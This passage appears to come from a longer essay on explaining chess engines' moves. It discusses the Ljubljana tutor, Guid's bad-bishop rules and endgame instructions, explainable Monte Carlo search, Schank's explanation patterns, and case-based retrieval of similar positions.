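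Bad moves are harder for the tutor to explain than good ones. Suppose White carelessly pushes a pawn and gives a black knight a strong square. Later in the principal variation, Black trades that knight for a bishop and damages White's pawns. The tutor will comment that the pawn push loses the bishop pair and weakens White's pawns. This is true, but the student should learn that the push gave the knight a strong square, and the position at the end of the line no longer shows this.

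A list of pros and cons can also leave the decision unexplained. In a game against Jan Timman, Nigel Short declined to win a pawn, and the grandmaster John Nunn agreed with him because Black would get active bishops in return. Crafty chose to win the pawn. The tutor's comment lists the extra pawn and Black's improved bishops, which is the same trade Nunn described. The disagreement is about how much the bishops are worth, and the comment doesn't include the weights.

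### Defining a bad bishop

An engine's features may be readable without being the ideas that players use. Guid's example is the "bad bishop". A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, and players call it bad when its own side's pawns stand on that colour and get in its way, especially in the centre.

Crafty has features related to the idea of a bad bishop, but they don't fully capture it. It penalises pawns on the bishop's colour by the same amount wherever they stand, and it counts the squares the bishop attacks. Guid takes a textbook position in which a black bishop on c8 is stuck behind pawns on e6 and d5. If those pawns stood on g6 and h7 instead, and a black rook stood on d7, no player would call the bishop bad. Yet its score on Crafty's features would be lower than before, because the number of pawns on its colour hasn't changed and the rook takes away one of the squares it attacks.

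Two experts, Guid himself and the woman grandmaster Jana Krivec, first tried to write rules for a bad bishop using Crafty's features. They then judged the bishop bad in 80 of 200 middlegame positions. Their rules agreed with these judgements 59% of the time, while answering "not bad" every time would have scored 60%. The sample was a difficult test for the rules, though, because it deliberately included many bishops that they had classified as bad.

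Guid then used a method in which a learning program and the experts take turns. The program learns rules from the examples and picks a position that its rules get wrong. The experts explain that one position, adding a new feature if the existing ones aren't enough. They first explained that many black pawns stood on the bishop's colour, and that the central ones limited the bishop most, so they gave each square a weight. In that position, pawns on d5, e6 and a6 count for 24, 16 and 2, a total of 42.

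The program could also prompt the experts to correct their explanations. They called one bishop bad because the pawns left it only one square to go to. The program then showed them a position where the bishop also had little room, but they had judged that bishop not bad. They realised that the second bishop had no bad pawns in front of it, so they added the presence of such pawns to their explanation of why the first was bad.

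After fourteen rounds the program had seven rules. They agreed with the experts on 94% of positions in cross-validation, which repeatedly learns from one part of the data and tests on the rest. When the rules classified a bishop as bad, the experts agreed 96% of the time. For commentary, this figure matters more than overall agreement if a wrong comment is worse than a missing one. Most of the improvement came from the new features. Without the experts' arguments, an ordinary rule learner scored 73% with Crafty's features and 91% with the new ones.

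These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The experts invented the features after seeing mistakes on the same 200 positions, and they could change their verdicts during the process. A new set of positions, judged by other players, would be a stricter test.

The rules also give a reason for the verdict, for example that pawns ahead of the bishop restrict it, but Crafty did not use that reason. Its search can find the pawn move that frees a bad bishop because the position a few moves later scores better on Crafty's cruder features. A comment about the bad bishop may therefore be accurate, and may even help a student predict the engine's move, without describing how the engine chose it.

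### Instructions for a hard endgame

Guid built a program for the ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king. It chooses its moves using the same reasons it gives to explain them. The ending is a win for White, but many players find it difficult. White has to force the black king into a corner of the bishop's colour, and people can't follow how a tablebase plays the ending.

Guid used the tablebase and an expert's knowledge to derive an ordered list of ten goals. At each point the student should choose the highest goal that White can achieve whatever Black does. Checkmate comes first. Lower goals include building a barrier around the black king and squeezing it, approaching the king from the side nearer the centre, blocking the king's way to the wrong corner, and bringing the knight closer. If none of the ten is possible, White should at least keep the kings close together.

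The expert and the learning program worked out these goals together. In one position, the program proposed driving the black king towards the edge of the board, but found that this could delay the mate. The expert suggested building a barrier instead. The program then searched for the position in which following this advice would do the most damage. It found one where a bishop move restricted the king but led to mate in 10, while the best move led to mate in 8. When the program showed him the bishop move, the expert said he wouldn't tell off a student for playing it. The move made progress, and a person wins this ending by reaching one goal after another, not by finding the shortest mate.

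In a sample game, White followed the goals against the best defence and gave mate on move 33, from a position where perfect play takes 31 moves. Michie had expected an understandable program to perform less well, and in this game it needed two extra moves to win.

Students still have to work some things out for themselves. The rule behind "block the way to the wrong corner" also requires White to keep the knight off the edge and not let the black king move away from the edge. Guid left out these conditions because he expected a person to see them. Students must also look three moves ahead to know whether a goal is achievable, which the expert thought reasonable for a club player. Guid had three chess teachers assess the instructions and four grandmasters judge whether the resulting play looked human. Their opinions are useful, but a better test would be to have students who can't win the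 ending read the instructions and then play the ending against a tablebase.

### Explaining a search

The Ljubljana tutor can treat the end of the principal variation as the goal of a move because Crafty's score comes from that one line. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses, instead bases its choice on thousands of simulated continuations. Baier and Kaisers note in *Towards Explainable MCTS* (2020) that two runs of the same program on the same position can build different trees and choose different moves.

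They suggest explaining such a search by first cutting the tree down to the few moves and replies that matter for the question, then summarising everything beneath each of them in terms that players know. They built tools for Connect Four and for Breakthrough, a game in which a player wins by getting a piece to the far side of the board. If someone asks "why not this move?", the Breakthrough tool compares that move with the program's choice by how often each piece gets captured in the simulations and how often each side reaches its goal squares. A similar comparison could answer the Chess.com player who asked why Stockfish didn't take a free rook.

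A piece that survives in 70% of the program's simulations after a move does not necessarily have a 70% chance of surviving in a real game, because the search spends most of its effort on moves that it already rates highly. Another display shows which pieces tend to survive when a side wins. A piece may survive in those games because it helps the side win, or just because winning sides lose fewer pieces.

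A more basic difficulty is that the search tree may not contain the reason for a choice. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a student who asks why a program suggested a timid move when a bold one would capture the queen. The capture might lead to such an obviously bad exchange that the search spent no time on it. To explain what is wrong with the capture, the program has to run a new search on it. That search can accurately show that the capture is bad, but the program originally rejected the move because its network or a rule of thumb gave it low priority, not because of a line it hadn't yet seen.

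The extra search can also change the decision. One of Baier and Kaisers' commands makes the program search a move the user prefers for longer, in case the first search rejected it too early. This helps someone who wants the best move, but the explanation may then come from a different search than the decision. Baier and Kaisers left user tests to future work, so nobody yet knows whether players find these tools helpful.

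Another approach is to have the program search for solutions that people can follow. Pálsson and two colleagues did this for Sudoku, the puzzle in which each row, column and box must contain the digits 1 to 9. A computer can solve a Sudoku by guessing a digit and going back when it leads to a contradiction. This works, but "every other digit failed eventually" is a poor explanation. Their solver combines search with techniques that people use, such as filling a square where only one digit still fits. Each technique carries a penalty, and the solver favours solutions with low penalties so that it avoids steps that are hard or impossible to explain.

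On one Sudoku board with ten moves left, the easiest path the solver found had a difficulty score of 33 and the hardest had 342. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so both paths end with the same digits, and choosing the easier one doesn't make the result worse. In chess, a move that is easier to explain may be a worse move. The Sudoku scores are assumptions about what people find difficult, so they would have to be checked against people solving puzzles.

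### What Stockfish lost

The tutor's method requires an engine that splits its score into named terms. When Stockfish had its hand-written evaluation, a program could subtract the values of thirteen terms at the start of a line from their values at the end. The network gives only "material" and "positional" values, so the same subtraction could show little more than that White's position has improved, which a player already knows from the score.

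One could keep an old hand-written evaluation just for comments. Guid's design would allow this because it separates the search from the features that describe positions. But in the position Sobczyk gives, the two evaluations disagree about which side is better. An annotator that combined them would recommend moves based on an evaluation that puts White ahead and explain them with terms that put Black ahead.

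When neural networks replaced hand-written evaluation formulas, programmers also lost a way to correct their programs. Sadikov and colleagues hoped that comments would help engine programmers see how their programs evaluate positions. If a comment revealed an absurd judgement in a hand-written formula, the programmer could find the term responsible and change its weight. A network has no single weight for a concept such as king safety. Pálsson has since tested which of the old concepts Stockfish's network has learned, but detecting a concept in a network does not yet give programmers a separate term to adjust.

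The loss is smaller than it may seem. Hand-written terms are often not the ideas that players use, as Crafty's trouble with bad bishops shows, and the Ljubljana tutor needed expert rules to turn such terms into decent comments. Stockfish also searched deeply, so even its thirteen readable terms mostly described positions many moves away.

### A true list of terms can miss the reason

Suppose White can choose between a quiet rook move and capturing a pawn. By the end of the line after the rook move, White's mobility has improved by 20 centipawns and king safety by 15. The capture would win a pawn, but the search finds a reply that traps White's queen, so the engine plays the rook move. A comment that the move improves mobility and king safety would accurately report the engine's evaluation but leave out the threat to the queen, which decided the move. The engine would play the rook move even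 if it gained nothing, and would take the pawn if Black couldn't trap the queen.

Comparing the final positions of both lines would solve this case, because White's queen would be missing from one of them. It wouldn't solve the case where White sees the trap in time and gives up a knight to save the queen. The comparison would then show the lost knight but not the threat to the queen. This is the same problem as the careless pawn push, and it is common in chess because players spend much of the game preventing things from happening.

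An annotator could report the threat by searching the positions along the line and checking what would happen if White ignored it. Sadikov and colleagues describe another solution for simple endings, by Herbeck and Barth, whose program follows the principal variation until it reaches a position where a stored rule gives the result, for example that White's pawn promotes first and with check. The program gives this rule as the explanation, and can do the same for alternative moves. The rule settles the outcome in these endings, but nobody has such exact rules for a middlegame, where an engine may reject a dozen moves for a dozen different reasons. A comment that included all of these reasons would be more faithful to the search, but too long for most players to finish.

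## Explanation patterns

Most of a grandmaster's comments on a game come from recognising something familiar, such as an isolated pawn or a trapped bishop, and knowing what usually follows from it. The Ljubljana tutor began with an engine's numbers and needed experts' rules to turn them into comments like these. A program could instead store the experts' reasoning and look for positions where it applies.

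### Reusing an old explanation

If someone asks why a team lost a match, most people give one of a few standard answers: the players were tired, or overconfident, or a key player was injured. Roger Schank, an artificial intelligence researcher at Yale, called a stored piece of reasoning like this an explanation pattern, or XP. Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, call XPs "fossilized explanations" because people reuse them without rebuilding the argument. They illustrate the six parts of an XP with the pattern "killed for the insurance money".

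| Part of the XP | Content in this example |
| --- | --- |
| The anomaly it explains | An untimely death |
| When it is likely to be right | The death was untimely or the victim heavily insured, and the relatives were unloving or the beneficiary is a suspicious character |
| When it may help without applying directly | The victim was rich, the relatives were unloving, or the beneficiary is suspicious |
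| The chain of beliefs | The beneficiary dislikes the victim and wants money, the insurance pays out on death, so the beneficiary kills the victim |
| A rule of thumb | Killing an insured person you dislike gets rid of them and makes you rich |
| Earlier episodes | Deaths in films, Mafia killings |

The chain of beliefs makes an XP adaptable. If one link doesn't fit a new situation, a program can replace that link and keep the rest.

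An XP doesn't have to be correct. In one of Schank and Leake's examples, a man tells an anti-war campaigner that he fought in his own generation's war, so now it is the campaigner's turn. People rely on reasoning like this even when it makes no sense, so a program that stores people's reasons also stores their mistakes. A library of chess XPs compiled before Thompson's tables would probably have included the mistaken theory of two bishops against a knight.

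### The death of a racehorse

Schank's group built SWALE, a program that explains surprising events in stories. It is named after a racehorse, the best three-year-old of 1984, who died suddenly a few days after a major victory.

SWALE first has to detect that something needs explaining. Its outline of a racehorse's life is a few years of racing, a few years at a stud farm, and then death. Swale died during his racing years, so the program classified the death as a premature event, one of its 14 types of anomaly. It then searched its memory for explanations of other premature deaths. One was that the animal had been run over, but SWALE rejected this because people supervise racehorses carefully.

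Next the program looked for anything unusual about Swale. He had died despite being in excellent physical condition, which led it to Jim Fixx, a runner who died when jogging overtaxed his hereditary heart defect. This explanation didn't fit either, because joggers are normally human, but the program could repair it by finding something else that would make Swale run. Its stored facts included that he often raced and often ate oats. Of these, racing would make him run, so the new explanation was that the exertion of racing overtaxed a heart defect and caused a heart attack.

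SWALE had no evidence of a heart defect, so it looked for other explanations. It found the old wives' tale that too much sex will kill you. Racehorses don't breed until they retire, so the program substituted thinking about sex for sex itself. This gave three more explanations: Swale became depressed and killed himself, he had an accident while distracted, or the excitement gave him a heart attack. SWALE ruled out suicide because it assumes that animals can't anticipate the effects of their own death, and it ruled out an accident because Swale was supervised. Excitement was possible but unconfirmed, whereas Swale's racing career confirmed that he ran, so the program chose the explanation it had adapted from Fixx.

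Schank and Leake judge an explanation by its relevance, believability and detail. A relevant explanation shows why the original expectation was wrong. Suppose a restaurant guide recommends a place that turns out to be bad. "The chef is incompetent" explains the bad meal, but "the guide praises restaurants that advertise in it" explains why the diner expected a good one. How much detail an explanation needs depends on who is asking. A car owner may only need to know whether the car needs repair, while a mechanic needs to know which part has failed.

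These standards suit chess well. The player on Chess.com who asked why Stockfish chose a knight check over a free rook expected winning the rook to be best. A relevant answer would explain why it wasn't best in that position.

SWALE also learns from an explanation it accepts. It compared jogging with horse racing, found that both involve physical exertion, and stored a more general XP about exertion and heart defects. When it read about another racehorse, Last Chance Louie, who died a few weeks after the Kentucky Derby, it tried this XP first and accepted it without changes.

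Nobody discovered what killed the racehorse Swale. The SWALE program chose the best explanation it could find in its memory, then generalised from it while the heart defect was still an assumption. A chess program can avoid some of this risk because it can check a claim about a position by playing out the moves.

### Several reasons for one sentence

Schild and Kerner (1994), in *Multiple Explanation Patterns*, extended XPs to criminal sentencing. They wanted to show a judge how other judges had reasoned about similar cases, and leave the decision to that judge. They had presented the work a year earlier at the *First European Workshop on Case-Based Reasoning* (Richter, Wess and colleagues, 1993).

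Schild and Kerner asked some judges in Tel Aviv for any story about robbery or rape that came to mind, to find out how judges remember cases. One immediately recalled "the impudent youngster on the horse". A young man had ridden up to a couple on a beach, torn an inexpensive gold chain from the woman's neck and galloped away. His sentence of two and a half years was relatively heavy because the judge treated his audacity as an aggravating circumstance. Schild and Kerner took an index from the judge's title for the story, a label that a program can use to find the case again. A second judge's account of sentencing and a set of factors from criminologists led to essentially the same indices. Schild and Kerner planned to test the indices on ten years of Israeli police data but had not yet done so.

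A judicial explanation pattern (XP) has five parts. In one example, a man received a three-month suspended sentence for indecent exposure. The XP contains a fact (this was his first offence), a belief (he is not dangerous to the public), a purpose (retribution), a plan (a light sentence) and an action (reduce the standard sentence).

Most legal cases involve more than one such reason, so Schild and Kerner combined several XPs into a multiple explanation pattern, or MXP. An MXP consists of general information about the offence, an XP for each relevant aspect of the case, and the final sentence. In one rape case, the standard sentence was six years and the offender received four months. The MXP explains the reduction with three XPs, for his lack of previous offences, his confession, and the woman's consent to sex with him the night before. Many people would reject the last as a reason for leniency.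 The MXP stores it in the same form as the others, but because each reason is separate, a reader can see which one to dispute.

The XPs don't show how much each reason counted. All three reasons favoured a shorter sentence, and two of them call for "extreme mitigation", but a reader can't see how they brought six years down to four months. Schild and Kerner accepted this because judges don't use a formula. The Ljubljana tutor's comment on the game between Short and Timman doesn't show how much each reason counted either.

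When a new case arrives, the program retrieves every stored MXP that shares at least one index with it. It keeps the MXPs that share the most indices, |N ∩ M|, where N is the set of indices in the new case and M the set in the stored one. Among these, it prefers the ones with the fewest indices that the new case lacks, |M \ N|, because an irrelevant factor in an old case may have influenced the sentence.

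### From sentencing to chess

Kerner then applied the same structures to chess, under Schild's supervision. In 1994 he presented a model that produces a written analysis of any chess position. In *Case-based evaluation in computer chess* (1995), he argues that chess programs played extremely well but offered too few evaluative comments. His model uses an XP to comment on each of the most significant features of a position, and an MXP to present the whole analysis, including a general evaluation.

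A second paper, *Learning strategies for explanation patterns* (Kerner, 1995), defines a basic game pattern as a minimal configuration of a few pieces and squares that describes a single salient feature. "White has a bad pawn structure" would not qualify, because it could refer to several different weaknesses.

A pawn is isolated, for example, if its own side has no pawns on the columns next to it, so a white pawn on d4 is isolated when White has no pawns on the c- and e-columns. The pattern has to include both columns, because a white pawn on either one would mean that d4 is not isolated. It doesn't need to include the kings or rooks. An XP for this pawn, with illustrative chess content, could use the five parts from the sentencing work as follows.

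| Part of the XP | Isolated white pawn on d4 |
| --- | --- |
| Fact | White has no pawns on the c- and e-columns |
| Belief | No white pawn can defend d4 or drive a black piece away from d5 |
| Purpose | Judge how the pawn affects White's position |
| Plan | Treat the pawn as a weakness |
| Action | Lower the evaluation of White's position slightly |

A student can learn more from this belief than from a penalty of, say, 15 centipawns, because the belief explains why the pawn is weak and suggests what Black might do about it, such as putting a knight on d5.

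An isolated pawn isn't always bad. The missing pawns on either side can leave lines open for White's pieces, and the pawn itself may be able to advance. A pattern that describes only one feature therefore leaves out much of what determines that feature's importance. The MXP has to make up for this by combining the features, perhaps into the judgement that White's active pieces compensate for the weak pawn.

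### Adapting a stored position

A case-based system starts its analysis of a new position from a stored one. To apply the retrieval rule from the sentencing work to chess, suppose the new position has three features: White has an isolated pawn on d4, a black knight on d5 blocks it, and White's bishops are active. The program has three stored positions to choose from.

| Stored position | Features | Shared | Extra |
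| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Isolated pawn, blocking knight, black passed pawn, exposed white king | 2 | 2 |
| B | Isolated pawn, blocking knight, active white rook | 2 | 1 |
| C | Isolated pawn | 1 | 0 |

The rule selects B. The program can keep the XPs for the pawn and the knight, remove the one for the rook, and take an XP for active bishops from elsewhere in its memory. This part of the adaptation is fairly easy because each XP describes one feature.

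The general evaluation is harder to adapt. Suppose B's evaluation was that the position is level because White's rook makes up for the weak pawn. If the program keeps this evaluation, it assumes that active bishops are worth as much as the active rook. A judge using the sentencing system could decide such a question, but a beginner using a chess tutor can't be expected to.

Counting features can also retrieve the wrong position. If White's king is in serious danger in the new position, that danger may matter more than all the other features combined, yet the rule counts it as one feature. A program using this rule might choose a stored position with two minor similarities over one with the same threat to the king. Schild and Kerner recognised this weakness and were developing a way to give XPs different weights. In chess, the weights would also have to depend on the other features, since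 an exposed king is in much more danger when the opponent still has a queen.

### Learning new patterns

Nobody could write an XP for every chess pattern by hand. Kerner describes five strategies that could produce new XPs, or parts of them, for any game: replacement, specialization, generalization, deletion and insertion. He developed these into 21 specific strategies for chess.

The illustrative examples below all start from an XP for an isolated white pawn on d4 with a black knight on d5. In this XP, the pawn is a weakness because it can't advance and no other pawn can defend it.

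- Replacement changes one element for another. If a black rook replaces the knight on d5, the pawn still can't advance. But White can now attack the blocking piece with a less valuable one, so the new XP should call the blockade less secure.
- Specialization makes the pattern narrower. An XP for the same pawn in an endgame could treat it as a greater weakness, because White has fewer active pieces to make up for it.
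- Generalization makes the pattern broader, for example by applying the XP to a blocked isolated pawn on any column.
- Deletion removes an element. Without the knight on d5, the XP can no longer claim that the pawn is unable to advance, and it may need to mention the advance as a chance for White.
- Insertion adds an element. With a second white pawn on d3, White has two isolated pawns on the same column. Neither can defend the other, so the new XP should be more critical.

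In most of these examples, changing the pattern is easier than working out the new explanation. A program needs no knowledge of chess to swap a knight for a rook, but to write a correct comment it has to identify which parts of the old explanation depended on the knight.

Generalisation carries the greatest risk. A program that also drops the blocking knight might conclude that every isolated pawn is a weakness. But in an endgame with both kings on the other side of the board, an isolated passed pawn on the a-column can win the game for White if the black king is too far away to stop it, even though under the XP it would count as a weakness. Schank and Leake limited this risk in SWALE by generalising only as far as the known examples required. A chess program that followed their policy might generalise from isolated pawns on d4 and e4 to isolated pawns in the centre, but not to all isolated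 pawns.

Even a cautious generalisation needs checking. A program could test a new XP by collecting positions where its pattern occurs and using an engine, or a tablebase in simple endings, to see whether the comment holds. If the comment was wrong in some positions, the program could look for a condition to add to the XP, as Guid's experts did for bad bishops.

### Judging a position without search

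Kerner's model evaluated positions statically, without looking ahead. He left search and a game-playing component for future work.

In some positions this is not a handicap. Suppose White has a king on e4 and a pawn on e3, and Black has only a king on e6. If it is Black's turn, the black king has to give way and White wins. If it is White's turn, Black can draw. Players call this relationship between the kings the opposition. An XP that included whose turn it is could give the correct result and the reason for it without any search.

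A position from the French Defence, a common opening, is much harder for a static XP. White has pawns on d4 and e5, a queen on d1, a bishop on d3 and a knight on f3. Black has a king on e8, a queen on b6 and a knight on c6, and Black is to move. Black's queen and knight both attack the pawn on d4. Only the knight on f3 defends it, because the bishop on d3 blocks the white queen. No white pawn can defend it, since the c-pawn is gone and the e-pawn has advanced past d4.

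A static XP would probably produce the comment that d4 is weak and that Black can win it. But after 1…Nxd4 2.Nxd4 Qxd4 3.Bb5, the bishop gives check and opens the line between the queens. Black has to deal with the check, and White then takes the queen. If Black first plays 1…Bd7 and White castles, the capture on d4 wins a pawn because the bishop on d7 prevents the check. The pawn has the same attackers and defender in both cases, so an XP based only on these pieces would produce the same comment for both.

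A larger library could include an XP for the discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another. Players know this pattern well, and it explains exactly what goes wrong. But Black doesn't face a discovered attack until the queen reaches d4, so the program has to look several moves ahead to find it.

SWALE's method suggests a way to combine search with XPs. The static XP creates an expectation that Black will win a pawn. A search finds that Black loses the queen instead, and this anomaly leads the program to the XP for discovered attacks. The student would probably ask why Black shouldn't take the pawn, and the resulting explanation would answer that better than either the static comment or the line of moves alone. It would also be relevant in Schank and Leake's sense, because it would show why the student's expectation was wrong.

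### What a student might gain

Kerner intended his system for weak and intermediate players. He claims that its analyses can help them get better at playing, understanding and evaluating positions, and making plans. He also suggests that the XPs it learns can draw attention to things players would otherwise overlook. The summaries of both papers describe the system as still under development, and neither reports results from players, so his claims about learning are best treated as hypotheses.

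These hypotheses are plausible because chess books teach in much the same way. A beginner who learns why an isolated pawn can be weak has something to look for in the next game. But the beginner may learn the rule without its exceptions, and start attacking isolated pawns even when they are well defended or the attack loses a queen.

The way a tutor presents an XP may also matter. In the workshop volume that Richter and colleagues edited, Schult and Reimann plan a case-based tutor for chess endgames and discuss a study of students learning mechanics from worked examples. The successful students more often noticed what they didn't understand and worked out for themselves the goals and conditions behind each step. This doesn't prove that explaining examples to oneself causes better learning, since stronger students may simply do it more. But it is a reason to compare a tutor that shows the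 isolated pawn and asks the student why it is weak with one that gives the whole XP immediately.

### Explaining the position or the move

The main objection to Kerner's approach as a way to understand an engine is that an XP explains the position, not the engine's choice. His model didn't play, so it had no decisions of its own to explain. If someone connected it to Stockfish, its comment on the isolated pawn would be the same whether Stockfish attacked the pawn, ignored it or gave up a piece on the other side of the board. A comment that doesn't depend on the move can't have process faithfulness or help anyone predict the engine.

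Similarly, judges told Schild and Kerner that they sometimes have a gut feeling about the right sentence and then look for precedents to justify it. The program can help with this by searching for an XP that fits a conclusion someone has already reached. The precedent may be a good argument for the sentence without being the reason the judge chose it. A program that searched for XPs to support Stockfish's moves would have the same problem, and with a large enough library it could probably find a plausible reason for many bad moves.

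Arguably, a learner needs to understand the position rather than Stockfish. A student who wants to know how to play against an isolated pawn gains little from learning which branches an engine searched. For this purpose, an explanation's accuracy and usefulness matter more than whether it faithfully describes how the engine chose its move. A chess teacher can explain a position well without knowing how Stockfish works.

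I think this reply succeeds for general lessons about a position but not for questions about particular moves.

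## Explaining a position by a similar case

When a pupil asks why an engine recommends a move, a coach might show an old game in which the same move won. A case-based explanation like this one explains a move by showing a past position where the same move or plan worked. A case is a stored position, along with what someone played in it and how that turned out. Kerner's program also retrieves stored positions, but with reasons attached. A plain case gives no reasons, so the player has to work out what the two positions have in common.

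According to George and Schaeffer, a player who remembers a master game may copy its move in an identical position, or treat the move as a suggestion in a similar one. Identical positions are rare after the opening, so most case-based explanations depend on judging that two different positions are alike in the ways that matter.

### Four steps and a lost pawn race

A case-based program retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises it to fit the new situation, and stores the result as a new case. Suppose White has a king on c3 and a pawn on a4, Black has a king on f7 and a pawn on h4, and it is White's move. Each side wants to turn its pawn into a queen, and neither king is close enough to stop the opposing pawn.

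The program's library contains a game with the same position, except that White's pawn stood on a5. White pushed the pawn to a6 and won.

1. The program retrieves this game because three of the four pieces are on the same squares.
2. It reuses the winning move, 1.a6.
3. A pawn on a4 can't reach a6 in one move, so the program revises the move to 1.a5, which keeps the idea of pushing the pawn.
4. After the game, it stores the new position with its move and result.

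With the pawn on a4 instead of a5, White loses. In the old game, White played 1.a6 h3 2.a7 h2 3.a8=Q, where "=Q" means that the pawn becomes a queen. This queen attacks along the diagonal from a8 to h1, so if Black also makes a queen on h1, White takes it and wins. With the pawn on a4, play goes 1.a5 h3 2.a6 h2 3.a7 h1=Q. Now Black's queen controls the same diagonal and will take any white queen that appears on a8.

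A six-ply search during the revision step would have found the problem. But a program that can search this far could have evaluated the position without the old game, which would then serve only as an illustration.

### Deciding by cases or only explaining by them

If someone attached a database of master games to Stockfish, the similar games it found might teach a player a lot, but like Kerner's comments, they would play no part in the choice of move. But if a program gets its move from a case, showing the player that case explains how the program made its decision.

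*ChessBERT Report* describes a network trained to choose a move with the help of several similar positions, which are retrieved from a database of 100 million. These positions may not explain the move, because the network may have learned to ignore them. A researcher could test this by replacing them with unrelated positions and checking whether the move changes.

*Toward Automated Knowledge Discovery in Case-Based Reasoning* (Weitl-Harms, Hastings and Powell, 2024) presents a program that chooses at least some of its moves using stored cases. The program starts with an empty library and collects cases by playing, a method called automatic case elicitation. Each case contains a board position, the move the program made there, and a rating between 0 and 1 for how well the move has worked.

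When the program reaches a position that matches stored cases, it goes through them from the highest rating down. For each one, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and plays the stored move if the number is below the rating. If it selects no case, it runs an alpha-beta search three plies deep. New cases start with a rating of 0.5. The ratings of the moves played go up after a win and down after a loss, and they change most for moves near the end of the game.

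Weitl-Harms and colleagues had ten versions play about 1,000 games each against Stockfish 14.1. These are six of them.

| Version | Games won |
| --- | --- |
| Search only, no case library | 6.3% |
| Exact matches, keeping only cases from won games | 7.3% |
| Exact matches, dropping cases rated 0.1 to 0.5 | 6.1% |
| Boards that differ by fewer than 3 pieces, keeping only cases from won games | 7.35% |
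| Boards that differ by fewer than 3 pieces, dropping cases rated 0.1 to 0.5 | 9.3% |
| Boards that differ by fewer than 5 pieces, dropping cases rated 0.1 to 0.5 | 7.05% |

The versions that drop cases rated 0.1 to 0.5 keep the very bad ones, so that the program can avoid repeating its worst mistakes.

Weitl-Harms and colleagues call the best result notable because Stockfish is rated above 3400, but Stockfish was probably playing below full strength. A program that looks only three plies ahead should almost never beat it at full strength, and this one won 63 of 1,000 games without any cases. The paper doesn't give Stockfish's strength settings. The comparison between versions of the program is more informative. Seven of the nine versions with a case library did better than search alone, though the gains were mostly small, and the 9.3% result is the best of nine attempts.

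The program's explanations also explain less than they first appear to. People can inspect the library, which Weitl-Harms and colleagues rightly count as an advantage over a neural network. But they didn't record how often the program used a case, and they expect that it rarely did later in the game. If so, the true explanation for most moves is the three-ply search. Even when a case did decide the move, its rating comes from the results of whole games, so a good opening move loses rating if the program blunders thirty moves later.

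### Which similarities matter

The version with the best result matches boards that differ by fewer than three pieces, so it would treat the two pawn races as the same position. Requiring an exact match would avoid this mistake, but the program would then rarely find a matching case.

Schank and Leake argue that the features worth comparing depend on what caused the event. The time is probably irrelevant if a car breaks down at 2 a.m., but it may matter a great deal if the car crashes then, because that is when the bars close. Similarly, which side gets a queen first matters in the pawn race, but it might not matter at all in a middlegame with the same pawns and more pieces. This makes retrieval somewhat circular, since a program needs a rough explanation of why a move works before it can find a good precedent for it.

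Researchers have tried several ways around this, including comparing parts of positions. In *On the Automatic Generation of Case Libraries by Chunking Chess Games*, Flinter and Keane (1995) describe how their chess program, Tal, could get its cases automatically by dividing grandmaster games into chunks. In psychology, a chunk is a group of pieces that a player remembers as one unit, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it. Players form chunks from pieces that stand close together, share a colour, or attack and defend each other. A program that stores chunks can reuse a familiar arrangement when the rest of the board is new, but it may miss relationships between distant pieces. The two pawns in the race stand on opposite edges of the board and never attack each other, so a program that used these criteria would probably put them in separate chunks.

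### Searching for positions like documents

Ganguly, Leveling and Jones (2014), in *Retrieval of Similar Chess Positions*, turn each position into a text and search a collection of games with ordinary document-search software. The text contains a "word" for each piece and its square, such as Qf3 for a white queen on f3. It also contains words for the squares each piece could move to, with a weight of

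w = 1 − 7d/64,

where d is the number of moves a king would need to get there. A queen on f3 therefore also counts as a queen on f2, with a weight of 57/64, or about 0.89. Further words record which pieces attack and defend which others, including attacks that would exist if a piece in between moved away.

Ganguly and colleagues indexed about 7.6 million positions from 96,397 games, leaving out the first twelve moves of each. Five colleagues with some knowledge of chess each contributed five test positions and rated the results on a five-point scale, considering both how similar a retrieved game looked and how much it would help someone analyse the test position. When the program used only the squares the pieces stood on, 3% of its first five results were relevant. Adding the squares each piece could reach raised this to 12%, and adding all the attacks and defences raised it to 42%.

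Relationships between pieces are a much better guide than their exact squares, although more than half of the first five results were still irrelevant. In one example, a retrieved position closely resembles the test position, but White should attack in the centre, while in the test position White's best chance is on the side where Black has castled. A student who followed the retrieved game would attack in the wrong place. There were few raters, none of them experts, and nobody tested whether the retrieved games helped anyone choose a better move.

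This encoding also fails on the pawn race. If the program searches with the winning position, the losing one matches three pieces exactly. Its pawn on a4 can move to a5, so the fourth piece also matches, with a weight of 0.89. The losing position therefore scores 3.89 out of 4 before the search software makes its own adjustments. No piece attacks or defends another in either position, so the words for attacks and defences can't distinguish the two.

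ChessBase's *Search for similar middle game structures* is a commercial tool of this kind. It finds games with similar pawn structures and sorts them by similarity, based partly on features such as rooks on open columns and king positions. It is better suited to questions about long-term plans, which often depend on the pawns, than to questions about a race that one move decides.

### Comparing what can happen next

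Evans and Turrini (2019), in *Similarity Measures based on Local Game Trees*, ignore how the board looks and compare the moves available from each position. Their simplest measure is the number of moves that two positions share, divided by the number of different moves that occur in either. If M₁ and M₂ are the sets of moves within the chosen depth,

P = |M₁ ∩ M₂| / |M₁ ∪ M₂|.

In both pawn races, White has eight king moves and one pawn move. The king moves are the same but the pawn moves differ, so the positions share eight of ten distinct moves, a similarity of 0.8 at a depth of one ply. Black's new queen appears only at the sixth ply, so a shallow comparison misses it.

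Another of Evans and Turrini's measures compares the shapes of the two trees of moves without requiring any moves to match. They tested it on traps, in which a move looks strong but allows a forced loss. Using no chess knowledge beyond the rules, it matched trap positions with later positions from the same traps with 85% accuracy. They want to use it to flag danger during a search. It would need more work to serve as an explanation, because two trees can have the same shape even when their moves have nothing in common that a player would recognise.

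### Similarity inside a network

A network could also learn its own measure of similarity. It turns each position into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and positions with similar numbers count as similar. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess engine, proposes this as a way to save search effort but notes that it was unclear how to train such a network.

Researchers have since found ways to train them, and the choice of training task determines what counts as similar. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) trains a network on 5 million positions with Stockfish's estimates of the winning chances. Two positions count as similar if these estimates differ by less than a set margin. This network should separate the two pawn races, because one is won and the other lost. But its training also groups a won pawn race with a middlegame in which White is about to give checkmate.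 A program that used this measure to find precedents could return a game that had the same result for a completely different reason.

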